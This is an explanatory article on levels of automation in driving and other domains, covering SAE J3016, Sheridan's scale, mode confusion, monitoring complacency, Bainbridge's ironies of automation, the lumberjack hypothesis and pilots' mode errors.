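# Levels of Automation, Mode Transitions and the Unsafe Valley of Automation

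## Levels, modes and transitions

A level of automation classifies how a person and a machine divide a task. Researchers developed the first widely used scale of these levels in the 1970s for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and people working on aircraft and cars later adopted the idea. Levels of automation are a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Giving part of a job to a machine changes the part left to the person, and problems tend to arise when the person misjudges what the machine is doing or must take over at short notice. Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study how drivers and automated vehicles cooperate, gave the name "unsafe valley" to regions of automation design where safety falls even though the machine does more.

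### One motorway trip

Suppose a commuter's car offers manual driving and two automated features. Both features follow examples in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The standard, better known as J3016, is the source of the Levels 0 to 5 that carmakers, regulators and newspapers use.

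From home to the slip road, the driver controls the car manually. She steers, sets the speed, watches the road and must deal with any failure. The car may brake by itself in an emergency, but this momentary help does not change her role or count as driving automation.

On the motorway, the driver switches on a Level 2 (partial automation) feature that keeps the car in its lane and holds a gap to the vehicle ahead. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but she still has to watch the road because the feature cannot recognise every object or event. If a faulty brake pulls the car to the left, she has to correct the steering or switch the feature off. If the feature stops working, she must take over the driving immediately.

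Then she reaches a traffic jam and engages conditional automation, Level 3. The car steers, controls speed and also watches the road. She may look away, but she stays in the driver's seat as what SAE International calls the "fallback-ready user", someone able to drive who will respond to an alert. This is a lighter duty than monitoring, just as a person can hear a fire alarm without watching it. If a radar sensor fails, the car alerts her, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while she gets ready. If a front tyre bursts, there may be no alert, and she still has to feel the car pull and bring it to the shoulder. She isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

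When the jam clears, the Level 3 feature reaches its limits and the car alerts her again. Normally she takes the wheel and drives to her exit. If she has fallen asleep, the car may stop in its lane and turn on the hazard lights, provided the manufacturer built in that function.

Her duties changed three times during one trip in the same vehicle. This is why SAE International assigns levels to the features in use rather than to the vehicle. "A Level 3 car" is an imprecise term for a car that has a Level 3 feature among others.

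### The basic terms

A mode is a state in which a machine responds to inputs and events by a particular set of rules. For example, lifting the foot from the accelerator slows a car in manual driving but changes nothing when cruise control is on. Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the machine is in. A car can have several modes at the same level of automation. Older papers may use "driving mode" differently, because the first edition of J3016 used it to mean the conditions in which a feature works.

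Those conditions are now called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which engineers designed the automation. One of SAE International's examples is a feature for low-speed motorway traffic in fair weather with good lane markings. A car can leave its domain while staying on the same road. For example, a Level 3 feature that needs visible lane lines may get through a short faded stretch by using a digital map or the car in front as a guide, but it has to hand control to the driver if the lines stay obscured for longer.

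A takeover request is the machine's signal that the human must resume control. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene" and reserves the term for Level 3, because a Level 4 car can handle an unanswered alert. The time budget is the time from the request until a collision or system limit. SAE's standard specifies only "at least several seconds" of continued driving.

A minimum risk manoeuvre is an action, such as stopping, that the automation takes to reach a safer state if nobody takes over. SAE International calls the resulting stable, stopped state a "minimal risk condition" but has no formal term for the manoeuvre. Level 4 automation must always be able to reach that condition unaided, except after a rare catastrophic failure. At Level 3 this ability is optional and may work only in some situations. For example, a car might be able to pull onto a free hard shoulder but be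 unable to reach the condition where there is none. The commuter's car, which stopped in its lane after she slept through the alert, performed a minimum risk manoeuvre in the wider sense, but the standard classes this kind of stop separately, as a "failure mitigation strategy".

A transition is the period in which control or monitoring passes between human and machine, or in which the machine changes mode. Many studies have used the word only for switching a function on or off or for changing the level of automation. In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) argued for counting changes in monitoring as well. By their definition, a driver who stops watching the road has gone through a transition, even though she has pressed no button and the car has detected no change.

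### Ten levels, four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published their ten-level scale in 1978, in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on human and computer control of undersea teleoperators. Sheridan and two co-authors restated the levels in 2000. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 on it acts without asking. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

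The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than its place in the middle of the scale suggests. At level 5, a car proposes a lane change and stays in its lane until the driver confirms. At level 6, it changes lanes unless the driver objects in time, so an inattentive driver has in effect agreed.

Most of the scale concerns choosing and acting, but machines also help people see and understand. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A night-vision display acquires information and leaves the rest to the driver. A collision warning also analyses the sensor data, but the driver decides and brakes. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and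 a gap to the car ahead, performs all four functions for speed and none for steering. So two systems with the same overall rating can leave different functions to the person.

### The SAE levels

For cars, the SAE scale has displaced the others. *A human factors perspective on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) called it arguably the best-known and most widely used taxonomy in research on automated driving. It sorts features by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which is everything needed from moment to moment to operate a car in traffic, but not choosing a destination. The fallback is whoever must act when the automation fails or reaches the limits of its domain.

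| SAE level | Who controls steering and speed | Who monitors the road and responds | Who is the fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and car (the car does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | Human, after a takeover request or an evident vehicle failure | Limited |
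| 4, high automation | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5, full automation | Car | Car | Car | Unlimited |

The driver's duties change most between Levels 2 and 3, when the car takes over monitoring, and between Levels 3 and 4, when it also takes over the fallback. At Level 4 the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep.

This table uses the April 2021 edition, which appears to be still in force in late 2026, since a standards catalogue lists SAE International's 2021 text as current. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) differs from the SAE text only in number, name and small editorial points. Its catalogue entry marks it for revision, and DIN, the German standards institute, lists a committee draft of a successor under the same title, from a project that began in August 2023.

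German research and SAE International use similar names for different levels of automation. The Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published its scale before SAE did. As Lu and colleagues summarise it, a driver must monitor permanently in "partially automated" driving, but not permanently in "highly automated" driving, and not at all in "fully automated" driving. SAE largely adopted these levels, added one at the top and changed the names. The German "highly automated" therefore corresponds roughly to SAE Level 3, conditional automation, whereas SAE's "high automation" is Level 4. Similarly, the German "fully automated" corresponds roughly to SAE Level 4, whereas SAE's "full automation" is Level 5. Many German experiments on "highly automated driving" test how people respond to takeover requests, which can confuse readers who assume the term means Level 4, where the car does not rely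 on a driver to take over.

### Duties on paper and behaviour on the road

A feature's level does not show what the driver and car are actually doing. SAE International acknowledges that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it designed the feature to do, and in SAE's view no complete set of tests could verify the choice. A driver who falls asleep with a Level 3 feature engaged is therefore still the fallback-ready user, and a feature designed for Level 5 keeps that level even after it meets a road it cannot handle.

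SAE International uses "role" to mean the role expected of the driver or system, whatever either does in practice. This lets lawmakers attach duties to a level, which they could not do if the level fell each time a driver neglected her part. But it also means that a correct level assignment is not evidence that people can perform the role it gives them.

*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) argues that the definition of Level 2 automation all but guarantees accidents like the one that killed Walter Huang, whose Tesla Model X hit a motorway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla's response was that he could not have been paying attention. Canellas and Haga, who had both worked on how people interact with automation in aviation and military operations, point out that Level 2 gives the car steering and speed and gives the driver "the remainder". They call this leftover allocation,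 in which designers automate whatever the technology permits and assume that the human can do the rest. The rest is mostly monitoring, and engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep that up for long. The driver must also judge when the feature is appropriate, without seeing its limits, and take over immediately when it is not. Canellas and Haga compare this to working with a teammate who alone has the instructions, who may stop at any moment without notice, and whose failures will be your fault. They argue that because scientists had predicted the accidents, a court could hold designers liable for precautions they did not take.

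Decades of research support the point about monitoring, but the argument from there against the scale itself is weaker. Canellas and Haga offer no new data, and the duties they criticize do not come from the numbering, because a car that steers well but misses some hazards needs a supervisor whatever its level is called. SAE International also states that its taxonomy imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of performance. Canellas and Haga have a stronger case against the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which adopted the categories as its own. When a regulator adopts a list of who does what, people can easily mistake it for a finding that each party is able to do it.

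Another complaint is that a single row of numbers looks like a ranking. SAE International insists that the levels are only names and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. It gives the example of airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Few people read the numbers that way. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point to suppliers who advertise "Level 2+", which implies that a system is close to Level 3 even though the driver must still watch the road. They attribute the problem to using one number for both the system's abilities and the human's responsibilities. Specialists also misapply the levels. Kim and colleagues class lane keeping assistance as Level 1, but the standard excludes it because it intervenes only momentarily.

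### The case for keeping levels

In a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, human factors researchers debated a paper by David Kaber on the assumptions behind frameworks of types and levels of automation. Several of the comments were critical. Canellas and Haga quote John Lee's warning that assigning functions to machines creates new functions for the people who manage them, which a list of assignments leaves out. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning asked in their title whether to throw the baby out with the bathwater. Forty years after proposing his own scale, Sheridan wrote that he had never meant it as "a prescription for designing automation", and he cited the US regulator's categories for cars as levels that did not suit their context.

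Mica Endsley, known for her research on situation awareness, defended levels of automation in "Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design". Designers of an automated system have to decide which functions the machine performs and how much authority it has, and a scale lets others examine that decision. It also lets researchers compare designs. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments which found that the side effects of automation, such as poor performance when the machine fails, grow with the degree of automation. Pooling those experiments required some way of ordering the systems in them.

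Industry and government use the levels as a first approximation. According to Kim and colleagues, carmakers use them to set rough goals for a new model and then switch to specific features, and policymakers do the same when they draft rules. An SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), credits the standard with giving engineers a common terminology and adds that later editions recognised the human roles. The levels are less useful to drivers. Kim and colleagues looked at the owner's manuals of six Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, and found that the manufacturers used their own product names instead of the levels.

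Critics have also struggled to produce anything clearly better. One study reviewed by Kim and colleagues looked for clearer names but found no best wording for Levels 2, 3 and 4, the levels that confuse people most. Other researchers have proposed adapting Sheridan's ten levels to cars, but a later review found that those levels also cause confusion. Kim and colleagues suggest describing the system's abilities separately from the human's responsibilities, and giving the public a few plain labels such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation". The suggestion is sensible, but it rests mainly on a three-hour workshop with seven European experts, which did not test whether drivers understand the labels.

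A description that separated the two would still cover only what people ought to do. Two drivers can use the same Level 2 feature on the same stretch of motorway, one watching the road throughout and the other glancing up now and then. Because the level is the same for both, Lu and colleagues proposed also recording driving states, which describe what the driver and car are doing at a given moment.

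## Why people monitor reliable automation badly

A driver who only glances at the road occasionally while using a Level 2 feature may well have watched it continuously at first. Lu and colleagues describe a driver's monitoring with a number, alpha, which is 1 when she is fully aware of the situation and 0 when, for example, she is asleep. If she lets the car steer and control speed but watches continuously, she is in "State 3". Once she stops watching continuously, alpha drops below 1 and she is in "State 4".

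The change can happen gradually. When the commuter steered for herself, she had to watch the road to stay in her lane. With the Level 2 feature on, she no longer has to. Failures are rare, so nearly every time she checks, the car is driving well. Reading a message on her phone is immediately rewarding and has so far done her no harm. She checks less often, partly because she has come to trust the car. Between checks, her knowledge of the traffic goes out of date. At 110 km/h the car covers about 150 metres in five seconds, and a motorcycle that was behind her may now be alongside. Then the car fails to recognise a stopped lorry. She has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose between braking and steering, and act. She starts later, and with older information, than a driver who has been steering all along.

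Automation can also hide a developing failure. Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that a controller correcting for a growing fault can "camouflage" it until nobody can control it any more. For example, if a car automatically steers against the pull of a slowly deflating tyre, the driver doesn't feel the pull that would have warned her.

### Four problems with one name

The result is what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, in which the operator no longer follows the situation closely enough to act on it promptly. The problem can have several causes, which writers on automation often treat as one.

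One reason is the vigilance decrement: people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. The classic demonstration is the clock test that Norman Mackworth devised in Britain in the 1940s. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made an occasional double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. A driver affected by the vigilance decrement has her eyes on the road but is slow to see the brake lights ahead.

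Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability justifies. NASA's aviation incident reporting system describes it as a lack of vigilance caused by "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". A complacent driver may be wide awake and able to spot brake lights, but she is reading her phone instead of watching the road. Mackworth's volunteers had no automation to rely on, so his results are not evidence of complacency.

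Loss of situation awareness is a gap in a person's knowledge of what is around her, what it means and what will happen next. The gap can remain after the inattention that caused it has ended. For example, a driver who has just looked up sees a lorry ahead but does not yet know whether the next lane is free.

People lose skill more slowly than they lose vigilance, but rest can restore only their vigilance. A driver who has let the car steer for years may see a lorry ahead, know that the next lane is free and still swerve too hard.

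### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong, as in the leftover allocation that Canellas and Haga criticise.

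Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. Something is probably also wrong with the plant when he has to take over, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual but has neither.

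An operator must also understand the process to work out a response to an unfamiliar fault, and people gain that understanding by running the process and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to a failure has no time for this and must act on very little information.

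Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The problem is worse if the designer brought in a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, since the operator then cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

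Bainbridge concludes that automation can make the hard parts of a person's job harder by taking away the easy parts. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

She reports no experiment of her own, and some of her premises apply to cars better than others do. The half-hour limit is stronger than Mackworth's results support, because his volunteers still caught most of the double jumps late in the session. Skill loss depends on how much a person still does by hand, and the commuter, who drives herself to the motorway every morning, gets practice that a plant operator who only monitors does not. The premise about an ageing picture of the situation applies most directly, since in traffic that picture can be out of date after a few seconds of looking away.

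### When people stop checking

The first experimental evidence of complacency came ten years after Bainbridge's paper. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated flight on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

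After about 20 minutes, people working with constant reliability were much worse at catching the routine's failures than people working with varying reliability. When monitoring was their only task, both groups caught failures very efficiently. Over these half-hour sessions, people stopped watching because they had something else to do, not because they tired of watching. A Level 2 driver with a phone is in the same position.

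*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes one such experiment in more detail. The researchers told all 24 participants that the routine was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. They programmed 16 malfunctions into each ten-minute block. With constant reliability, the routine caught 14 of them in every block for half the group and 9 for the other half. With variable reliability, it alternated between 14 and 9.

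The difference in detection between constant and variable reliability was significant in every block except the first. After the fourth block, people using variable-reliability automation were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among those using constant-reliability automation. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. Detection then improved in the constant-reliability group but remained below that of the variable-reliability group.

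More surprisingly, people with constant reliability did about equally badly whether the routine missed two or seven malfunctions in ten minutes. If they had matched their checking to the risk, those with the worse routine would have checked more. The researchers had based their prediction on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. The results fit that idea, although the experiment did not measure what participants believed about the routine.

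Even the better routine missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, far more often than a driver would tolerate from a car. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also do harm at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but did not test this. The result also doesn't mean that designers should make automation less consistent. Bainbridge had already warned against raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

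The 1992 report also describes an experiment on returning to manual work, in which 24 young adults did three tasks by hand for ten minutes. For most of them, the computer then took over one task for ten minutes before they resumed all three, and they repeated this cycle four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance after the return to manual work. Yet in their reports afterwards, participants had noted only 25% to 50% of the small deviations in the automated task, depending on which task it was. People can evidently start to miss much of what a machine does within minutes of it taking over, long before their own skill suffers.

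In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people recover when automation fails. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that offers or makes decisions, and varied how much control the person kept. When the expert system failed, people took longer to decide for themselves, and the slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one. This could affect even a driver who never looks at her phone, because she can watch the car choose a gap in traffic without judging the gap herself.

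### The lumberjack hypothesis

If people lose more awareness when a machine does more, the most capable automation should cause the most trouble when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack hypothesis, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Under this hypothesis, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with a navigation system for surgeons. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate when it works, but leave them worse off when it makes an error.

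Their main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Lu and colleagues cited in support of the hypothesis. Linda Onnasch was its lead author. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, in settings such as process control and aviation. The team ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated. A system ranked higher if it did more within one of the four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or extended to a later function. The team then ranked the results and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means scores rose with every step up in automation, −1 means they fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

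| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task after the automation failed | 3 | 0 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence supported both parts of the hypothesis, but it was stronger for the benefit than for the cost. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The team tested only for effects in the direction it expected. If it had tested for effects in either direction, neither the losses after failure nor the losses in situation awareness would have been significant at the usual 5% level. The method also uses ranks, so it cannot measure how large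 any of the losses were.

The losses became marked when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall, and the correlation with routine performance was +0.68. The proposed explanation, which is close to that of Endsley and Kiris, is that people who still choose the action themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. This would put a collision warning on the safer side of the line and a Level 2 feature, which chooses and carries out the steering and braking, on the other. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The location of the line is plausible, but other laboratories still need to check it.

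The meta-analysis found no safe intermediate level of automation, since each increase seemed to add some risk along with its benefit. This contrasts with Endsley and Kiris's earlier suggestion that intermediate automation offers the best compromise.

A more automated system can be safer overall even if each of its failures does more damage. Suppose one system fails once in 100 trips and causes an average of £100 of damage per failure, while a more automated system fails once in 1,000 trips and causes an average of £500. The average damage per trip is £1 for the first system and 50p for the second. The lumberjack hypothesis concerns the damage per failure, so a designer also needs to know how often failures happen.

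### Nuclear crews who did not fit the pattern

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, the critics of levels of automation from the previous section, doubt that such findings apply to complex workplaces. Like the sociologist Charles Perrow, they think simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, not just in degree. Their own experience comes from realistic control rooms. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists automation studies from 1997 to 2004, most of them in the simulator of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

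Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the hypothesis with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although the hypothesis predicted it would fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

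Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal *Human Factors*. Their most important objection is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer system that guided crews through the procedures worked throughout, so it would not be surprising if it helped them deal with the fault. They also object that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance when something fails. With only eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues think the original paper gave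 this too little weight.

The objection about the valve is convincing. The experiment is not a good test of what happens when automation fails, so it cannot support Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion that the hypothesis has little to offer designers. It does show that more automation need not impair experts when something other than the automation goes wrong, and handling such faults is a large part of the job in a power station. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, report a similar result from another complex control setting. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect extends to real work settings. The debate has since moved on to what should count as an automation failure.

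The distinction matters less for drivers than for control room operators. When a Level 2 feature misses a stopped lorry, the driver faces the hazard and the automation failure at the same time. She also has far less training than a nuclear crew and no colleagues to notice what she has missed.

### Attention in Level 2 cars

A common explanation for drivers' poor monitoring is that they have too little to do. UDV's *Automated driving*, a page by the German insurers' accident researchers, explains this with the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that people perform demanding tasks best at moderate arousal. Monitoring a Level 2 feature on a motorway is monotonous, so the driver's arousal is low and she performs poorly.

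The driving studies support only part of this account. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) that compared Level 2 with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and do other things when the Level 2 feature was on, but their mental workload did not differ significantly. Drivers may turn to their phones even when they find supervising a car about as demanding as driving it.

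The workload result is hard to interpret because researchers disagree about what their measures mean. In many studies, drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds. Researchers normally take slower responses to mean higher workload, but Vasta and Biondi mention an earlier experiment in which the researchers took poorer responses during Level 2 driving to mean lower workload. Gaze direction is less ambiguous, so the finding on looking away deserves more weight.

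A few of the pooled studies recorded people's driving over weeks or months. Noble and colleagues (2021) collected data from 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, the drivers looked away more often and for more time in total, and their longest glances away were longer. They were more likely to browse on their phones, but not more likely to do non-driving tasks overall. Dunn and colleagues (2021) got different results from two groups. The 30 drivers in one group looked away more and did more visual or manual tasks with Level 2 on, but the 120 in the other did not. Cooper and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive for at least 40 minutes a day over six to eight weeks, and found no difference between Level 2 and manual driving in signs of fatigue or in how often drivers handled other things.

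Recordings of ordinary driving can also be misleading, because drivers choose when to switch the feature on. If they prefer to use it on quiet stretches of motorway, some of the extra glances may be due to the quiet road rather than the automation.

There is even less evidence on how attention changes with use. Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed ten drivers for four weeks. Later in the trial, but not earlier, the drivers handled their phones more with Level 2 on than with it off, as we would expect if they had become complacent. But the sample was very small, and the drivers' overall involvement in other tasks was no higher with Level 2 on than in manual driving.

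Studies differ on how response times change during a single drive. Biondi and colleagues (2023) tested 71 people over 160 minutes and found that response times rose faster with Level 2 on than in manual driving. McDonnell and colleagues (2023) tested 30 drivers over 72 minutes and found that responses were slower overall with Level 2 but became quicker as the drive went on.

Two other on-road studies in Vasta and Biondi's review compared people with different amounts of Level 2 experience. In both, the more experienced users gave more attention to other tasks while the feature was on. This fits the idea that drivers gradually check less as they gain experience, but neither study followed the same people over time. The difference could also arise because drivers who like to do other things at the wheel are keener to buy and use cars with Level 2 features.

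## How operators lose track of the active mode

Even a driver who watches the road the whole time can be wrong about which mode her car is in. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) reviews three on-road studies of the Tesla Model S in which people drove in one mode while believing they were in another. None of these cases led to a hazard, but in one of the studies, by Banks and colleagues (2018), the mix-ups were frequent even though the drivers were alert and keen to stay in control. SOTIF, or "safety of the intended functionality", concerns dangers from a system that works as designed, and these include mode confusion because it can happen without a fault in the car.

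### Two state machines

Engineers describe a device with several modes as a state machine: a list of modes plus rules for which events move the device from one mode to another. The operator has her own mental model of the device, made up of the modes she knows about and the rules she thinks apply. Mode confusion occurs when the device's actual mode differs from the current mode in her model.

Suppose a car has manual control, ordinary cruise control and adaptive cruise control, and the driver steers in all three modes. In manual control she also controls the speed. Ordinary cruise control holds the set speed even behind a slower vehicle. One press of a button switches on whichever kind of cruise control the car used last, and pressing the brake pedal returns the car to manual control.

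A commuter always uses adaptive cruise control, but her husband borrowed the car yesterday and used ordinary cruise control. This morning she presses the button once, which turns on the last mode used, and believes that adaptive cruise control is on. On an empty motorway she can't feel the difference, because both modes hold 110 km/h. Then she comes up behind a lorry doing 80 km/h, and her car doesn't slow down as she expects. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, it would cover a 50-metre gap in six seconds.

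The driver could also lose track of the mode without touching anything. Suppose she has correctly selected adaptive cruise control and slush then covers the radar. The car drops to ordinary cruise control and replaces one small dashboard symbol with another. She knows what both symbols mean but has no reason to look at them at that moment.

She had the wrong rule in mind for the button, whereas in the slush she knew the rules but missed an event. Van der Ploeg and colleagues similarly distinguish between misunderstanding how a system works and misperceiving what it is doing. They add a third cause, failing to see what the system's behaviour means for safety. The distinction matters for design because a better explanation of the button would not have helped her notice the slush.

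An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something its operator did not expect. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener summed up the reaction in questions such as "What is it doing now?" People often discover through such a surprise that they were confused, sometimes long after the confusion began. In a Tesla study by Wilson and colleagues (2020), drivers tended to learn of their mistakes from the car's unexpected behaviour or from the researchers rather than from the display. One 51-year-old man realised that the car was not steering itself when he noticed that he was having to steer. He saw only then that the large blue symbol for automatic steering was missing from the dashboard.

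### Putting probabilities on beliefs

The two state machines show how confusion can happen but not how often. Janssen and colleagues (2019) add probabilities in *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*. Their first example is a car with the same three modes. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves between states that an observer cannot see directly, and each state produces visible signs with certain probabilities. Here the hidden states are the car's modes, and the driver's beliefs take the place of the signs.

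The model specifies the probability that a car in mode *i* will be in mode *j* at the next step, and the probability that a driver in mode *i* believes she is in mode *k*. For any given mode *i*, each set of probabilities adds up to 1, because the modes cover every possible next mode and every possible belief.

Janssen and colleagues leave the probabilities as symbols. The following invented numbers show how the calculation works.

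| Actual mode | Share of driving time | Driver believes: manual | Driver believes: cruise control | Driver believes: adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 50% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Cruise control | 10% | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 40% | 2% | 3% | 95% |

The dangerous case is when ordinary cruise control is on but the driver believes it is adaptive. This happens for 15% of 10%, or 1.5%, of driving time, which is 54 seconds in every hour. Altogether, she spends 40% of driving time believing that adaptive cruise control is on, and she is wrong for 2 of those 40 percentage points. So whenever she relies on the car to brake for traffic, there is a 5% chance that it will not.

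In the long run, the shares of driving time depend on how often the car changes mode. If the radar failed more often and the car spent 20% of the time in ordinary cruise control, the dangerous combination would double to 3% of driving time, even if the driver read the display as well as before.

Janssen and colleagues borrow two terms from signal detection theory for the possible errors. In a miss, the driver believes the automation is on when it is off, so she fails to act. In a false alarm, she believes she has to act although the automation is on. A miss is usually worse, but in a false alarm, a driver who thinks she has full manual control may be startled when the car speeds up by itself.

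In the simple version of the model, the driver's belief depends only on the current mode, so her chance of being confused is the same however she got there. In reality, a driver who has just missed a mode change is almost certain to be confused, while one who chose the mode on purpose is probably not. Janssen and colleagues address this limitation in their second example, a Tesla Model S, by splitting one mode into several.

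In that car, one pull on a lever switched on adaptive cruise control, and two quick pulls added automatic steering, which made it a Level 2 system. Turning the wheel switched off the steering but left adaptive cruise control on. A driver could therefore end up with only adaptive cruise control in three ways. She might have wanted it. She might have turned the wheel to return to manual driving and now wrongly believe that she controls the speed as well, which is a false alarm. Or she might have pulled twice but had only one pull register, and now wrongly believe that the car is steering, which is a miss. The car behaves the same way in all three cases, but they are separate modes in the model because the drivers believe different things. By this count the car has at least six modes, only one of which fits the usual description of Level 2.

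A driver can also correct her belief. If the car starts to drift out of its lane on a bend, she may realise that it isn't steering and pull the lever again. On a straight road she may not find out for some time.

The framework is useful for making designers write down which mode changes are possible and what people are likely to believe after each one. It cannot yet predict how often drivers of a real car will be confused, because the probabilities would have to be measured first. They are difficult to measure because confused drivers react late, but van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that distracted or overloaded drivers do too.

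### What pilots miss

Airline pilots had these problems well before drivers did. Around 1990, Nadine Sarter and David Woods began studying how pilots used the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route. They collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by it and observed crews learning to fly a newly automated aircraft.

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator of the Boeing 737's automation, and published the results in 1994. They chose events for the simulated flight that would expose gaps in what pilots knew about the modes. The pilots managed routine tasks well but had trouble when something unusual happened and time was short. In one event, they had to abandon a take-off while the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, was still engaged. Many pulled the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, which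 could then have pushed them forward again.

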